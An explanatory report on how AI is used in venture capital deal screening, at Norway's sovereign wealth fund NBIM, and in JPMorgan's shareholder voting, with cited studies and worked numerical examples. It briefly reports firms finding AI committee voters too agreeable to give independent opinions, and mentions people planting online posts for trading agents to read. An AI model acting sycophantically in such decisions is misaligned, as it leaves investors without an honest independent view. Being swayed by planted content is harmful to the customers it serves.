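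With their current $250 million, agents could hardly move the share price of a company like Ford, but they could move that of a small, little-known one. If they put 2% of their money into one such company on the same morning, they would be trying to buy $5 million of its shares. If only $2 million of those shares normally trade in a day, this could push the price up sharply, and the customers whose agents bought last would pay the most. Someone who already owned the shares would also have a reason to plant favourable posts online for the agents to read.

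## How algorithms choose deals in venture capital and private equity

A venture fund gives money directly to a start-up, whereas an agent that buys Ford shares for a saver normally pays whoever sold them, not Ford. A start-up that is running out of cash may close if nobody invests, so software that picks start-ups could help determine which companies exist. At most venture firms that use such software, it shortlists start-ups for the partners (the senior people who run the fund), who then choose among them.

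A company can survive being rejected by venture capital firms. Catalini, Guzman and Stern (2017), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that most companies that list on the stock market or find a buyer do so without venture capital. But a company that must spend heavily for years before it can sell anything may have no other source of funding.

### From the first search to the board seat

A typical US venture firm considers about 200 start-ups and invests in four, according to *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025). Investors traditionally found candidates through people they knew. EQT, a Swedish investment group, built a platform called Motherbrain to search more widely. In slides from 2022, EQT described one model that looks for proven founders who are quietly starting something new, another that spots emerging trends, and a third that ranks companies so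 that deal teams know which to look at first. SignalFire, a US venture firm, has a similar platform called Beacon, which tracks skilled staff as they move between companies.

Software has the most influence at the next stage, screening. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people at venture firms that make heavy use of AI. One firm's system takes in about 1,000 start-ups a week and narrows them to a few dozen. At another, only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. These firms are not typical. F-Prime Capital's *Data in VC, Part 1* estimates that only 5% of venture firms employ a software engineer, data engineer or data scientist. But many smaller firms filter start-ups using a commercial database, which doesn't require such staff.

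In due diligence, the detailed check before investing, AI reads contracts, compares sales figures with those of similar companies and drafts parts of the investment memo. In *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, Fu and Taylor (2024) used mobile phone signals to measure how long investors spent with a start-up's employees before investing. Investors spent less time when they were busy or the deal was in demand, and less time was associated with more volatile results. A firm could use the time AI saves for more of these meetings, or to close the deal before its rivals do. Hellmann and colleagues' interviewees strongly emphasised speed.

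The investment committee then decides, and at almost every firm its members are people. Several firms tried giving an AI a non-binding vote, but worried that it was too agreeable or too fragile to give an independent opinion. The funds' own investors also expect a person to answer for each decision. Software compares the proposed price with past deals, while partners and lawyers negotiate the terms. A person takes the board seat and any control rights the firm has won.

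Private equity firms use similar tools on older companies, which have years of accounts to analyse. EQT also uses Motherbrain to find "add-ons", smaller companies that a business it already owns could buy. According to an article in EQT's magazine, an analyst can take 20 to 25 hours to test whether a company fits a private equity firm's strategy, and one firm, Clarum, is trying to cut that to three. Being overlooked matters less for these companies than for start-ups, because a profitable company carries on under its present owners.

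### Has an AI committed money by itself?

The best-known candidate for a venture firm run by an algorithm is QuantumLight, co-founded by Nik Storonsky, who runs the financial app Revolut. Axios (2025) reported that its $250 million first fund would put investment decisions "entirely in the hands of an AI", and that the last venture firm to try this eventually stopped using the machine. QuantumLight closed a $500 million second fund in August 2026, and The Next Web's *Revolut’s Nik Storonsky closes a $500m fund for his algorithm-run venture firm* (2026) again described a firm where software makes the decisions instead of partners.

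QuantumLight's model, Aleph, shortlists the top 4% of targets, and a team of experts always carries out the due diligence and makes the final decision, according to the investment platform Raison (2026), which quotes QuantumLight's chief executive, Ilya Kondrashov. This is consistent with Finextra's report that the model had recommended all 17 of the firm's deals up to May 2025. The team can reject Aleph's recommendations, but it doesn't seem to invest in companies that Aleph hasn't recommended.

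So QuantumLight delegates rejections to software and keeps human review for investments. The software rejects 96 of every 100 targets, and those rejections stand unless somebody intervenes. Automatic rejections also stand by default at any other firm that uses an automatic screen, including firms that would say their people make every decision.

Two anonymous firms interviewed by Hellmann and colleagues have gone further. One has a committee of two partners and a model, and discusses a deal only if the model favours it. The other has no conventional committee and delegates the decision fully, investing when several models agree. But it only joins funding rounds that another investor leads, on terms it has set in advance. Correlation Ventures, a US firm that has long used a statistical model to choose deals, also relies on other investors to lead.

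The lead investor negotiates the price and usually does the most thorough checks, so a start-up that attracts an algorithmic co-investor has generally already convinced a human investor. Some algorithms also use the human investors' records to choose deals. Aleph scores the individual partner leading a deal, and one quantitative fund in the interviews ignores founders' backgrounds and looks at how well their earlier investors have done. These funds have delegated the decision to invest, but the start-ups they back would often have raised the money anyway. That would change if algorithms began to lead rounds, or if each one rated a start-up more highly because other algorithms favoured it.

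### The good companies nobody sees

Suppose 10,000 start-ups are looking for money and 200 of them will succeed. A screen selects 60% of the 200 and wrongly selects 10% of the rest.

| | Will succeed | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to people | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Rejected by the screen | 80 | 8,820 | 8,900 |

With the screen, the partners see 120 good start-ups, compared with only about 22 if they looked at 1,100 chosen at random. But even partners with perfect judgement could not fund the other 80 good start-ups, because they never hear of them.

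They also have little reason to check the rejected companies, since one in 111 of them is good, compared with about one in nine on the shortlist. Many firms are also cutting or not replacing the junior analysts who might have done the checking. Some firms loosen the screen to avoid losing unusual founders. If the looser version catches 80% of the good companies and wrongly passes 30% of the others, people will see 40 more good companies but have to review 2,000 more in total. The person who sets that threshold therefore makes a large investment decision before the committee meets.

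Missing those 80 companies is a bigger loss than it looks, because a venture fund often earns most of its profit from one or two companies. If one of the 200 will be worth more than all the others combined, and the screen is as likely to miss it as any other good company, there is a 40% chance that the partners will never see it.

A start-up's prospects depend most on whether other firms use the same screen. If a good company approaches five firms whose screens make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so about two of the 200 good companies would be rejected by all five. If the five firms rely on the same score from the same supplier, 80 would be. Hellmann and colleagues found that firms which subscribe to the same databases end up with overlapping lists, though many add their own data and scoring, so actual screening falls somewhere between these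 two cases.

### Do models choose better than investors?

It is hard to compare a model with human investors because we can't see how the companies they rejected would have done with their money. If a rejected company failed, it may have been a bad company, or it may have failed because it didn't get the money. Often nobody recorded what happened to it.

Lyonnet and Stern avoided much of this problem by using French government data on 121,936 new companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010, whether or not they had venture capital. They trained a model on the first three groups, using information an investor could easily have had at the start, and tested it on the fourth. Investors often backed companies that the model ranked highly. The median venture-backed company ranked above 83% of all companies by predicted chance of a successful exit, meaning a sale or stock market listing. But investors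 also backed companies that the model predicted were likely to do badly.

The researchers then estimated each company's multiple, the value of an investor's stake divided by what it cost. If a company has revenue of €4 million after five years, and companies in its industry typically sell for twice their revenue, it is valued at €8 million. An investor who bought 20% for €400,000, and whose stake fell to 15% as others invested, would hold €1.2 million, a multiple of 3. By these estimates, investors would have raised their average multiple by 40% if they had dropped the half of their portfolios that the model ranked lowest, and by nearly 200% if they had invested only in the model's top 1% of companies.

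The second figure is too high to take literally, since many of those companies may not have wanted venture capital. When Lyonnet and Stern considered only companies in the same industries and places as venture-backed ones, the gain fell to 50%. The best companies might also have demanded a higher price, but in the workshop slides on the study (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025), the advantage disappears only if the terms on the model's picks would have been worse for investors than those of about 92% of deals. A harder objection to answer is that revenue after five years is a poor measure of companies such as drug developers that are still running trials.

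Diag Davenport avoided the problem of hidden outcomes by comparing start-ups with an index fund instead of with other start-ups. He studied 16,054 start-ups that had been through accelerators, programmes that train and often fund young companies. He trained a model on data from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on data from 2014 to 2016. LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* reports that replacing the investments the model predicted would be bad with the S&P 500 would have raised investors' cumulative return by 10%, before fees and costs. Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* reports that up to half of the investments were predictably bad. Davenport's gain is smaller than Lyonnet and Stern's but more believable, because anyone can buy the S&P 500. It is also evidence of a narrower skill, since the model only had to identify which investments to avoid.

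The studies agree that human investors give too much weight to the founders. In the French data, graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get venture capital as their effect on a company's prospects justified. Founders in Paris were twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examined the scores one firm gave its deals. The team score best explained whether a start-up raised at least $1 million, but it did not explain larger financings or success. The market and product scores explained those better.

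### Familiar founders and new ideas

A model can correct these habits or copy them, depending on the data used to train it. The French model was trained on how companies performed, and it selected more women and fewer graduates of elite schools than the investors did. A model trained on which companies investors funded will tend to select the kinds of founders they preferred.

The screen in the example could have this fault without anyone noticing. Suppose 160 of the 200 good companies have founders who resemble past successes. If the screen catches 70% of those 160 companies (112) and only 20% of the other 40 (eight), it still catches 60% overall. But the partners see only eight of the 40 good companies with unusual founders, and if they train the next version on companies they have funded, it will have even fewer such examples to learn from. Some firms remove gender from the data or reduce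 the weight of famous universities and employers, which helps only if other details don't reveal the same information.

The fault can extend to ideas as well as people. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli measured how closely each start-up's description of its business resembled those of earlier venture-backed companies in its industry. Venture firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools shifted towards start-ups that resembled earlier ones. Within that group they got better at avoiding failures, but they became less likely to pick the rare major successes. In an HEC Paris interview, *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, he explains that past data are useful for judging companies like past ones but of little use for judging a company that is really new.

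Cautious firms might be more likely to adopt such tools, so Bonelli also looked at the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made software companies much cheaper to start. Investors in the affected industries suddenly had more candidates to sort and more reason to automate. The result held up, but the test isn't conclusive because cheap computing may also have changed what kind of company people founded. The tools also predate today's language models.

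Melissa Crumling, a finance researcher at Drexel University, found that venture firms made about 20% more investments a year outside their usual regions and industries after becoming data-driven. In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, she counts a firm as data-driven from the year it hires its first data scientist or similar employee. These firms were particularly likely to fund first-time founders and people who had not attended elite universities. Growth alone does not explain the shift, since firms that hired a new partner in the same year did not show it.

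Both findings can be right. A first-time founder in Ohio who sells payroll software is new to a Californian firm's network, but the business is familiar. The findings are harder to reconcile on big successes. Bonelli finds that these become rarer, while Crumling finds that they are more common among the out-of-network companies that survive their early funding rounds. But a higher rate among survivors doesn't guarantee more successes overall. Software probably widens the search for people and places more reliably than the search for ideas.

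### Language models reading founders' CVs

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can pick successful founders from their education and careers alone. It covers 9,000 anonymised founders, mostly of US companies started between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if their company sold or listed for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

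| Model | Successful founders it caught | Share of its picks that succeeded | Unsuccessful founders it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 13% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 29% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 54% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro identified about as many good founders as the screen in the example, but people would have had to review nearly 2,900 start-ups instead of 1,100. Real screens also use data on hiring, web traffic and funding, so they may do better. GPT-5 was far too selective to be a good screen, though it might be reasonable as a second opinion.

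Chen and colleagues conclude that several models beat leading venture firms. Success is much more common in the benchmark (9%) than among real start-ups at that stage (1.9%), so they adjusted the human results upwards and warn that the comparison may not hold. The models' results can instead be adjusted down to the real success rate, at which 190 of 10,000 founders would succeed. If GPT-4o picked successful and unsuccessful founders at the same rates as in the benchmark, it would choose about 31 of those 190 and 383 of the others. About 7% of its picks would succeed, compared with 5.6% for the best venture firms.

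That still makes the model look better than it is. Start-ups that did moderately well seem to fall outside both of the benchmark's groups, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The venture firms' 5.6% also comes only from companies that accepted their money, while GPT-4o could pick any company.

The risk that models simply remember the founders is lower than in an ordinary back-test, because Chen and colleagues removed names, employers and dates. When they hid only the founder's name, the success rate of GPT-4o's picks rose from 29% to 46%, which they attribute mainly to the model recognising people. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search could still identify 15% of a sample of successful founders from the fully anonymised profiles, down from 77%. All these models are more than a year old, so the benchmark is better evidence that a CV carries some information than of how well the best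 current models would use it.

### Start-ups that write for the machine

Hellmann and colleagues heard of founders who adjust their websites and profiles to match the keywords they think AI looks for in initial screening. Some investors consider this resourceful and expect to catch any exaggeration in a later meeting, while others have added checks.

A later meeting protects the fund from a bad investment but doesn't help the founders who were crowded out. If better keywords double the share of weak companies that pass the example's screen, from 10% to 20%, staff will have 2,080 companies to review. If they have time for only 1,100, the firm must make the screen stricter, and it will then reject some good start-ups that described themselves plainly.

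A founder can easily change a company's website, and may also describe an odd idea as a version of a familiar one, or hire staff earlier than the business needs them because the databases treat a burst of hiring as a sign of momentum. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that companies will reshape themselves to suit the models that fund them. This concern applies better to young start-ups than to large listed companies, because start-ups have less to fall back on.

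### Finding a company is not the same as getting in

Many venture investors would say that selection is the easy part. A good start-up can often choose its investors, so returns depend on whether the founders want a particular firm's money, what price it negotiates and how much it helps afterwards. One of Hellmann and colleagues' interviewees estimated that a small, close group of firms backs more than two thirds of all unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion). Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, found that the individual investor on a start-up's board matters more than the firm. Even QuantumLight has to persuade founders to take its money. Kondrashov says Revolut's brand and the firm's ability to help start-ups find customers have got it into the most competitive rounds.

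The reply is strong on access but weaker on negotiation. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups. One sells for $1 billion and the rest return nothing. If the fund ends up with 10% of the winner, it gets its $100 million back. If it had negotiated 12%, it would have received $120 million. Access matters as much as selection, because the fund would have nothing if its screen had rejected the winner or if the founder had turned the fund down.

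As more firms get the same alerts, they will earn less from spotting a good company, and Hellmann and colleagues expect bargaining power to shift towards founders. This applies to founders the software ranks highly, who may have several offers within days. Founders with low scores don't get a meeting where they could persuade an investor.

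## How pension and sovereign wealth funds use generative AI

Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds supply much of the money that venture and private equity firms invest, and own large stakes in listed companies. The largest sovereign wealth fund, Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, was worth 22,683 billion kroner (over $2 trillion) at the end of June 2026, according to European Pensions' *Norway's GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026* (2026). It owns an average of 1.5% of the world's listed companies, according to King's *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (2026). Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), uses generative AI (AI that produces text or code) in nearly every part of its work, but says that people still decide what to buy and sell.

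NBIM is unusually keen on AI and unusually open about it. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, once called companies that fail to adopt it "complete morons", and the fund has topped a global ranking of pension fund transparency three years running. Other large funds may use AI less, or use it just as much but publish less about it.

### From office work to trading

All 680 employees of Norway's sovereign wealth fund use AI daily and more than half write code with it, according to Tangen's opening statement to a parliamentary committee, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026). They use Anthropic's Claude mainly to build tools that gather information for their own decisions, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026).

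| Degree | What the AI does at NBIM | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Writes code, compiles reports, drafts agendas for company meetings | Correct and use the result |
| Research | Reads news and filings on about 7,000 companies, tests the case for an investment | Draw the conclusions |
| Recommendation | Flags risky companies, produces investment signals, suggests larger or smaller trades | Accept or reject it |
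| Part of a decision | Helps determine when to trade | Choose what to own |

In 2025 NBIM began using language models to screen every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. The models search public information, look further where they find signs of forced labour, corruption or fraud, and write a summary. Staff receive the summary within 24 hours of the purchase and always review it before deciding whether to sell.

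NBIM's *Strategy 25 close out report* lists investment signals among its uses of AI, along with predicting changes in market indexes and deciding how to reinvest dividends. Some of these are probably ordinary statistical models rather than generative AI. The report doesn't specify whether a signal is one of many things a manager glances at or determines most of the manager's trades.

Tangen told Reuters that NBIM does not automate investment decisions, and that as a long-term investor it is under less pressure to do so than a high-frequency trader. The exception is AI that analyses when to trade. Suppose one manager wants to sell 100 million kroner of a share today and another will want to buy 60 million of it tomorrow. If both trade in the market at a cost of 0.2%, the fund pays 320,000 kroner. If software predicts the purchase and the seller waits a day, the fund can move 60 million between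 the two portfolios and sell only 40 million in the market, which cuts the trading cost to 80,000 kroner. The fund trades at a different time but ends up with almost the same holdings. *Strategy 28*, NBIM's plan for 2026 to 2028, calls for matching more orders inside the fund and trading more through automated algorithms.

In the same plan, the fund promises that technology "will augment our judgment, not replace it". Stian Kirkeberg, who leads the fund's AI work, went somewhat further, telling Reuters that the fund will eventually trust agents with some limited decisions "and we just monitor what it does". That would replace human review with delegation for those decisions, but he said it won't happen yet because the tools still make mistakes.

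According to *Strategy 28*, NBIM handles 49 million transactions a year and has automated 98% of them. That percentage could easily mislead. NBIM elsewhere gives it alongside its count of settled trades, so it seems to describe processing, the work of moving money and shares after somebody has decided to trade.

### Which savings NBIM has measured

NBIM's best-known claim is that AI has made its staff more than 20% more productive, the equivalent of about 136 extra employees. The figure comes from a survey in which employees reported their own gains. They had some reason to overstate them, because Tangen had told them to "get on board or find a new place to work", according to Top1000funds' *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge* (2025). People may also remember the time a chatbot saved them on a draft and forget the time they spent checking it.

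Savings on single tasks are more believable. Reports on the fund's investments in 16 languages used to take days to compile and now take ten minutes, according to Semafor's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025). King describes an assistant that drafts agendas for about 3,200 company meetings a year. Each meeting takes a manager around three hours to prepare. If the assistant halved that time, it would save 4,800 hours a year, or the work of about three people. NBIM would need dozens of equally useful tools to save the work of 136 people.

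The accounts don't show a gain of that size either. Internal management costs fell from 0.030% of the fund in 2022 to 0.023% in 2025, but the fund grew by 71% over those three years. Based on year-end fund values, costs rose from roughly 3.7 billion kroner to 4.9 billion, and the number of employees rose from 572 to 678. Both might have risen faster without AI, so the accounts don't rule out such a gain.

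The largest reported savings are in trading costs. Tangen told parliament that these fell by 30%, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025, and that AI was a significant part of the reason. The close-out report also gives a fall of about 30%, but puts it at 5.8 billion kroner and attributes it to better market conditions, reorganised trading teams and closer relationships with brokers as well as AI. Neither figure measures what AI saved. Top1000funds' *Attacking on all sides*, from August 2025, reported that Tangen expected to save $400 million a year in trading costs and had achieved close to $100 million, about a billion kroner. To isolate AI's share, NBIM could let the software time a random half of its orders and compare the costs. The 4.8 billion kroner is only about 23 kroner for every 100,000 in the fund.

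Tangen also told parliament that AI helps his staff make better decisions. The investment results neither support nor refute this, because NBIM introduced some of the tools only in 2025 and nobody knows how its own stock pickers would have done without them. From 2023 to 2025, those stock pickers lowered the fund's return by 0.02 percentage points a year relative to its benchmark, the index that the Norwegian finance ministry sets for it. The fund as a whole trailed the benchmark in all three years, mainly because of property.

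There is no clear test of the company screens either. NBIM says that in several cases the AI flagged a company and the fund sold its shares before the market reacted, but a fair count would also include flagged companies whose shares rose after the sale. Selling companies over such risks lowered the return on the fund's shares by 0.04 percentage points in 2025, very roughly 6 billion kroner, though it has added 12 billion since 2012. Most of those sales predate the language models, so the loss is weak evidence of how well the AI works. Still, avoiding risky companies cost about as much in 2025 as the fund saved on trading over three years.

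### Hiring a manager who uses models

NBIM pays outside firms to invest about 5% of the fund. At the end of 2025, they managed 1,062 billion kroner under 111 mandates, which are contracts to invest part of the fund in an agreed way. From 2023 to 2025, they raised the whole fund's return relative to its benchmark by 0.06 percentage points a year, or about 1.2 points a year on the money they managed. Choosing outside firms has recently added more to the fund's relative return than NBIM's own share picking.

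A pension fund can also delegate decisions to a model indirectly, by hiring a manager that uses one. For example, a pension fund might forbid its staff to let AI make any investment decision, then put $500 million of its members' savings into a systematic fund where machine-learning models supply a fifth of the signals, as they did in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund. Its staff might need permission to summarise a prospectus with a chatbot, yet its rules would not cover the models that help trade the $500 million. The manager could later raise the models' share of the signals to half without the pension fund breaking its rules or making a new decision.

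It can be reasonable for a pension fund to restrict its staff's use of chatbots while hiring an outside manager that uses AI. The manager has specialists and controls that the fund lacks, and the restriction may exist mainly to stop staff from leaking confidential data. But if the trustees adopted it because they wanted a person behind every investment decision, it does not ensure this, because it does not cover the manager.

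Tangen's statement that NBIM doesn't automate investment decisions also leaves out the outside managers it hires, though this gap is probably small. NBIM uses them mostly for emerging markets and smaller companies, where it wants local knowledge, so many are likely to be traditional stock pickers.

### What a client can see

NBIM can see far more of its outside managers' work than most clients can. Thomas Larsen, who leads the team that oversees them, told a conference at Stanford that Claude has access to daily trading data for every outside manager since 1998. When he receives a manager's portfolio, he can ask Claude what all his other managers in the same market were doing at the time. This could reveal crowding that no single manager would notice, such as six of them selling shares in the same bank in the same week.

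Another system scores how managers trade, for example whether they make money when they bet against the crowd or buy just before a company reports its results. It suggests that those with good timing "swing bigger" and that those who lose money by trading do the opposite. Top1000funds reports that the managers who saw it were eager to learn more. Here the client's AI influences the manager. If the managers all follow one system's advice, they may become more alike, which would weaken the case for hiring many of them.

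Such scores need a lot of data. Suppose 100 managers have no skill at timing, so each trade is as likely to be right as wrong, and a client judges each manager on 50 trades. About ten managers will get at least 60% right by luck, and the client will tell them to bet more. Over 1,000 independent trades, almost none would reach 60% by luck. NBIM's long records are therefore an advantage, and a small pension fund that copied the scoring system with only two years of data could do harm.

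Trading data also doesn't show why a manager traded. If a manager replaces a written rule with a neural network that makes similar trades, the client will see no change. The client can spot a jump in daily turnover from 4% to 8% of the portfolio within days and ask about it, but like AXA Rosenberg's clients, it may notice the effects of a change without being able to find the cause.

For the rest, a client has to ask. It could require the manager to report when learned models take over more of the decisions, who may change their parameters, and who can stop them. Some pension funds already put similar questions to the companies they own. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from a US shareholder advocacy group, found that none of the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their policies for voting at company meetings, but some smaller ones did:

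- San Francisco's and Vermont's public pension funds expect boards to disclose how they oversee AI. They may vote against directors if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders.
- Railpen, a British pension fund, expects accountability, risk management and transparency, and also considers harm to society.

CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' fund, took a less formal approach, asking executives at 18 companies how AI was affecting their workforces. All these efforts concern AI at the companies, rather than at the pension funds themselves or the managers they hire. Railpen's expectations would also work well for investment managers. Waiting for material harm would work much worse, because a faulty model can lose money for years before a client can distinguish its losses from bad luck.

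NBIM expects companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems. A quant firm would resist explaining all of this because its models are trade secrets, but it could let the client's specialists inspect its controls without handing over the code.

### Ordinary software, or a filter on what people see?

NBIM seems to use generative AI mostly as ordinary productivity software, which helps employees write code faster and prepare better for meetings. Data suppliers, search engines and junior analysts were already selecting what managers read before the managers started using Claude. The fund also stays close to its benchmark, so a published formula determines where most of the money goes, whatever the AI does. At the end of 2025, NBIM expected the fund's return to be within 0.37 percentage points of the benchmark's in about two years out of three.

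The screens differ because they help decide which companies get human attention. King describes an agent that searches all 7,000 companies for problems such as reputational damage and passes what it finds to analysts. Suppose 100 of the 7,000 are hiding serious wrongdoing, and the agent flags 300 companies, including 70 of the guilty ones. The analysts can clear the 230 innocent companies, but the other 30 guilty ones are among the 6,700 that the agent didn't flag. The fund stays invested in those 30, whereas a venture firm doesn't invest in the companies its screen overlooks.

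Spot checks would probably miss the problem. If analysts examined 100 unflagged companies at random, they would have only a 36% chance of finding even one of the 30. A better test would use scandals that broke after the model's training ended, and give the model only information that was public before they broke.

False alarms are a danger mainly at small companies. NBIM finds AI particularly valuable in emerging markets, where a local newspaper may be the only one to report a scandal. Its staff are also least able to check the AI's work in these cases. If the model mistakes one company for another with a similar name, the reviewer may have only the model's summary to rely on. She can ask a colleague who reads the language, but she has a reason to hurry because the warning is meant to let the fund sell before other investors react.

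There may also be fewer people who might catch such errors. In Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025), Tangen said AI had been "a real game-changer" for the fund's climate work. But Larsen worries that he is destroying his own supply of future decision-makers by giving AI the tasks he learned from as an analyst twelve years ago. The fund's AI screening may also have more work to do. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a government-appointed committee recommended giving Norges Bank, the central bank that NBIM belongs to, more responsibility for following up on the companies in the portfolio.

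AI also influences how the fund votes. NBIM scores companies on how well they disclose issues such as climate risk, using AI to extract the data and estimate figures that companies don't report. The scores inform the fund's votes, which numbered 108,325 in 2025. Portfolio managers took part in the voting decisions at 613 companies, which made up 64% of the value of the fund's shares. The thousands of others are mostly smaller holdings, where someone who knows the company well may be less likely to check the score.

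NBIM is the largest shareholder in many listed companies, according to *Leading by Example* (2026), a study of its practice of announcing its votes in advance. NBIM publishes its votes five days before each meeting and says research indicates that other shareholders follow its lead. There is no evidence that a wrong estimate has changed one of its votes, but if one did, a director could lose more votes than NBIM itself holds.

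## How AI is entering shareholder voting

Norway's fund uses AI to score companies before it votes at their meetings. JPMorgan's asset management arm went further in January 2026, when it stopped using proxy advisers, the outside firms that research company ballots and recommend how to vote, for its votes at US companies. An in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ took over much of their work. The AI makes recommendations, but the firm's voting rules leave the decisions to people or to guidelines that people wrote.

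### From a share to a vote

A share usually carries one vote at the company's annual meeting. Shareholders elect directors, give their opinion on executives' pay, approve mergers and vote on proposals from other shareholders, most of which don't bind the company. Few attend, and most instead send in a form, called a proxy, that authorises somebody else to cast their votes.

When a saver buys into a fund that owns Ford shares, the fund owns the votes and its manager normally casts them. Only investors who hold the shares on a set date can vote, so a fund that sells its shares after that date may still have votes at the company's meeting. If the fund has lent out its shares, it normally can't vote them, because the borrower becomes their legal owner.

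A large asset manager has many votes to cast. J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in 2025 and ended the year with 31 stewardship specialists, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). If each specialist had worked 1,800 hours and spent them all on voting, they would have had about 33 minutes per proposal. Portfolio managers and analysts help, but the specialists also spend much of their time meeting companies.

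Managers could vote less, and Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, discussed why they don't in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. Many lawyers trace the habit of voting to a 1988 letter in which the US Labor Department treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of the manager's fiduciary duty. The SEC took a similar position in 2003. It never required managers to vote on everything, but many came to think voting was safer than explaining why they hadn't.

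### What it means to follow a proxy adviser

Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the US market for proxy advice. They read each company's documents, recommend a vote on each item and can also cast the vote. Daly said many managers use the recommendations as their default instructions, which take effect unless somebody changes them. This is delegation even without AI. Daly also pointed out that overriding any default takes a lot of effort.

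Suppose funds that automatically follow one adviser hold 30% of a company's votes, and the other shareholders split 60 to 40 in favour of the chief executive's pay. If the adviser recommends voting for the pay, the pay gets 72% support. If the adviser recommends voting against it, support falls to 42% and the vote fails, even though the other shareholders vote the same way in both cases.

This influence is hard to measure in real votes because a bad pay plan may lose support and attract a negative recommendation for the same reasons. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, addressed this problem using a cut-off that ISS applied in 2010 and 2011. ISS examined a company's pay more closely if its shareholder returns over both one and three years were below the median for its industry. Companies just below the cut-off closely resembled those just above it but were more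 likely to get a negative recommendation. As a hypothetical example, if falling below the cut-off raised that likelihood by 20 percentage points and lowered average support by five points, each negative recommendation would have reduced support by 25 points.

Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative ISS recommendation reduced support in pay votes by 25 percentage points. This is strong evidence that ISS changed votes rather than just predicting them. But the estimate applies to companies near the cut-off about fifteen years ago, and several large managers have since built up their own voting teams. Glass Lewis also announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering its standard house recommendations in 2027 and help clients apply their own policies instead.

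### Who decides at JPMorgan

From the 2025 voting season, JPMorgan's investment teams and voting specialists no longer saw the advisers' recommendations. From 1 April 2026, JPMorgan also stopped using the advisers' research and data on US companies, except where it has a conflict of interest or must delegate the vote.

The Wall Street Journal saw the January memo announcing the second step. Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes an excerpt in which Proxy IQ manages the votes, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan's stewardship report, published three months later, describes a more modest role for AI in which it assesses filings, aggregates data and summarises research. A summary leaves more of the judgement to the reader than a recommendation does, but both can influence the vote.

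J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) set out who makes the decision:

| Kind of vote | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| A guideline prescribes the answer | The written guideline, unless staff override it and record why |
| Case by case, but familiar | The official who administers the voting, working with specialists and investment staff |
| Case by case, and escalated | Portfolio managers, and sometimes a committee |
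| Shares held only in certain index portfolios | An outside voting service may decide |

So press reports that the firm had cut "all ties" with the industry were exaggerated. Outside services still transmit its votes everywhere and decide some of them, and its staff may still read outside research on companies in other countries. The figure of "more than $7 trillion" in many of the reports is also misleading, because it includes JPMorgan's wealth management business. The asset management arm managed $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025, of which only $1.28 trillion was in its equities business.

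AI can affect a vote even where a written guideline decides it. Suppose a guideline opposes any director who sits on more than four boards. If the AI misses the fifth board in a director's biography, the program applies the rule correctly to the wrong number, and the resulting recommendation would not look odd enough for anyone to question.

At the other extreme, some votes take a lot of human work. In a 2025 fight over the board of the energy company Phillips 66, JPMorgan's staff met both the company and the activist investor challenging it. They backed two of the activist's four candidates because they wanted directors with refinery experience but did not want to endorse a break-up of the company. An AI could have prepared the background research, but the vote also depended on what the staff wanted the result to signal.

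### Did the 2026 results shift?

Average support for shareholder proposals at US companies rose to 27.9% in 2026, its highest in recent years, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Proxy IQ can explain very little of this rise. Even if JPMorgan's entire $1.28 trillion were in US shares, it would be less than 2% of a market worth about $70 trillion. If the firm had switched from opposing every proposal to supporting every one, average support would have risen by only about two percentage points.

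The mix of proposals also changed. Shareholders submitted 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951, and the number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). These proposals tend to get less support than others. Suppose 100 environmental and social proposals get 16% support each and 100 proposals about how companies are governed get 30% each. The average is 23%. If 47 of the environmental and social proposals disappear, the average rises to about 25% without any investor changing a vote.

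Support for management was also rising slightly before Proxy IQ existed. Stewart (2026), in *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, found that 50 large US managers gave management's own resolutions 95.6% support on average in 2025, up from 95.0% in 2024. A rise in JPMorgan's support for management in 2026 would therefore, by itself, be weak evidence that Proxy IQ had an effect.

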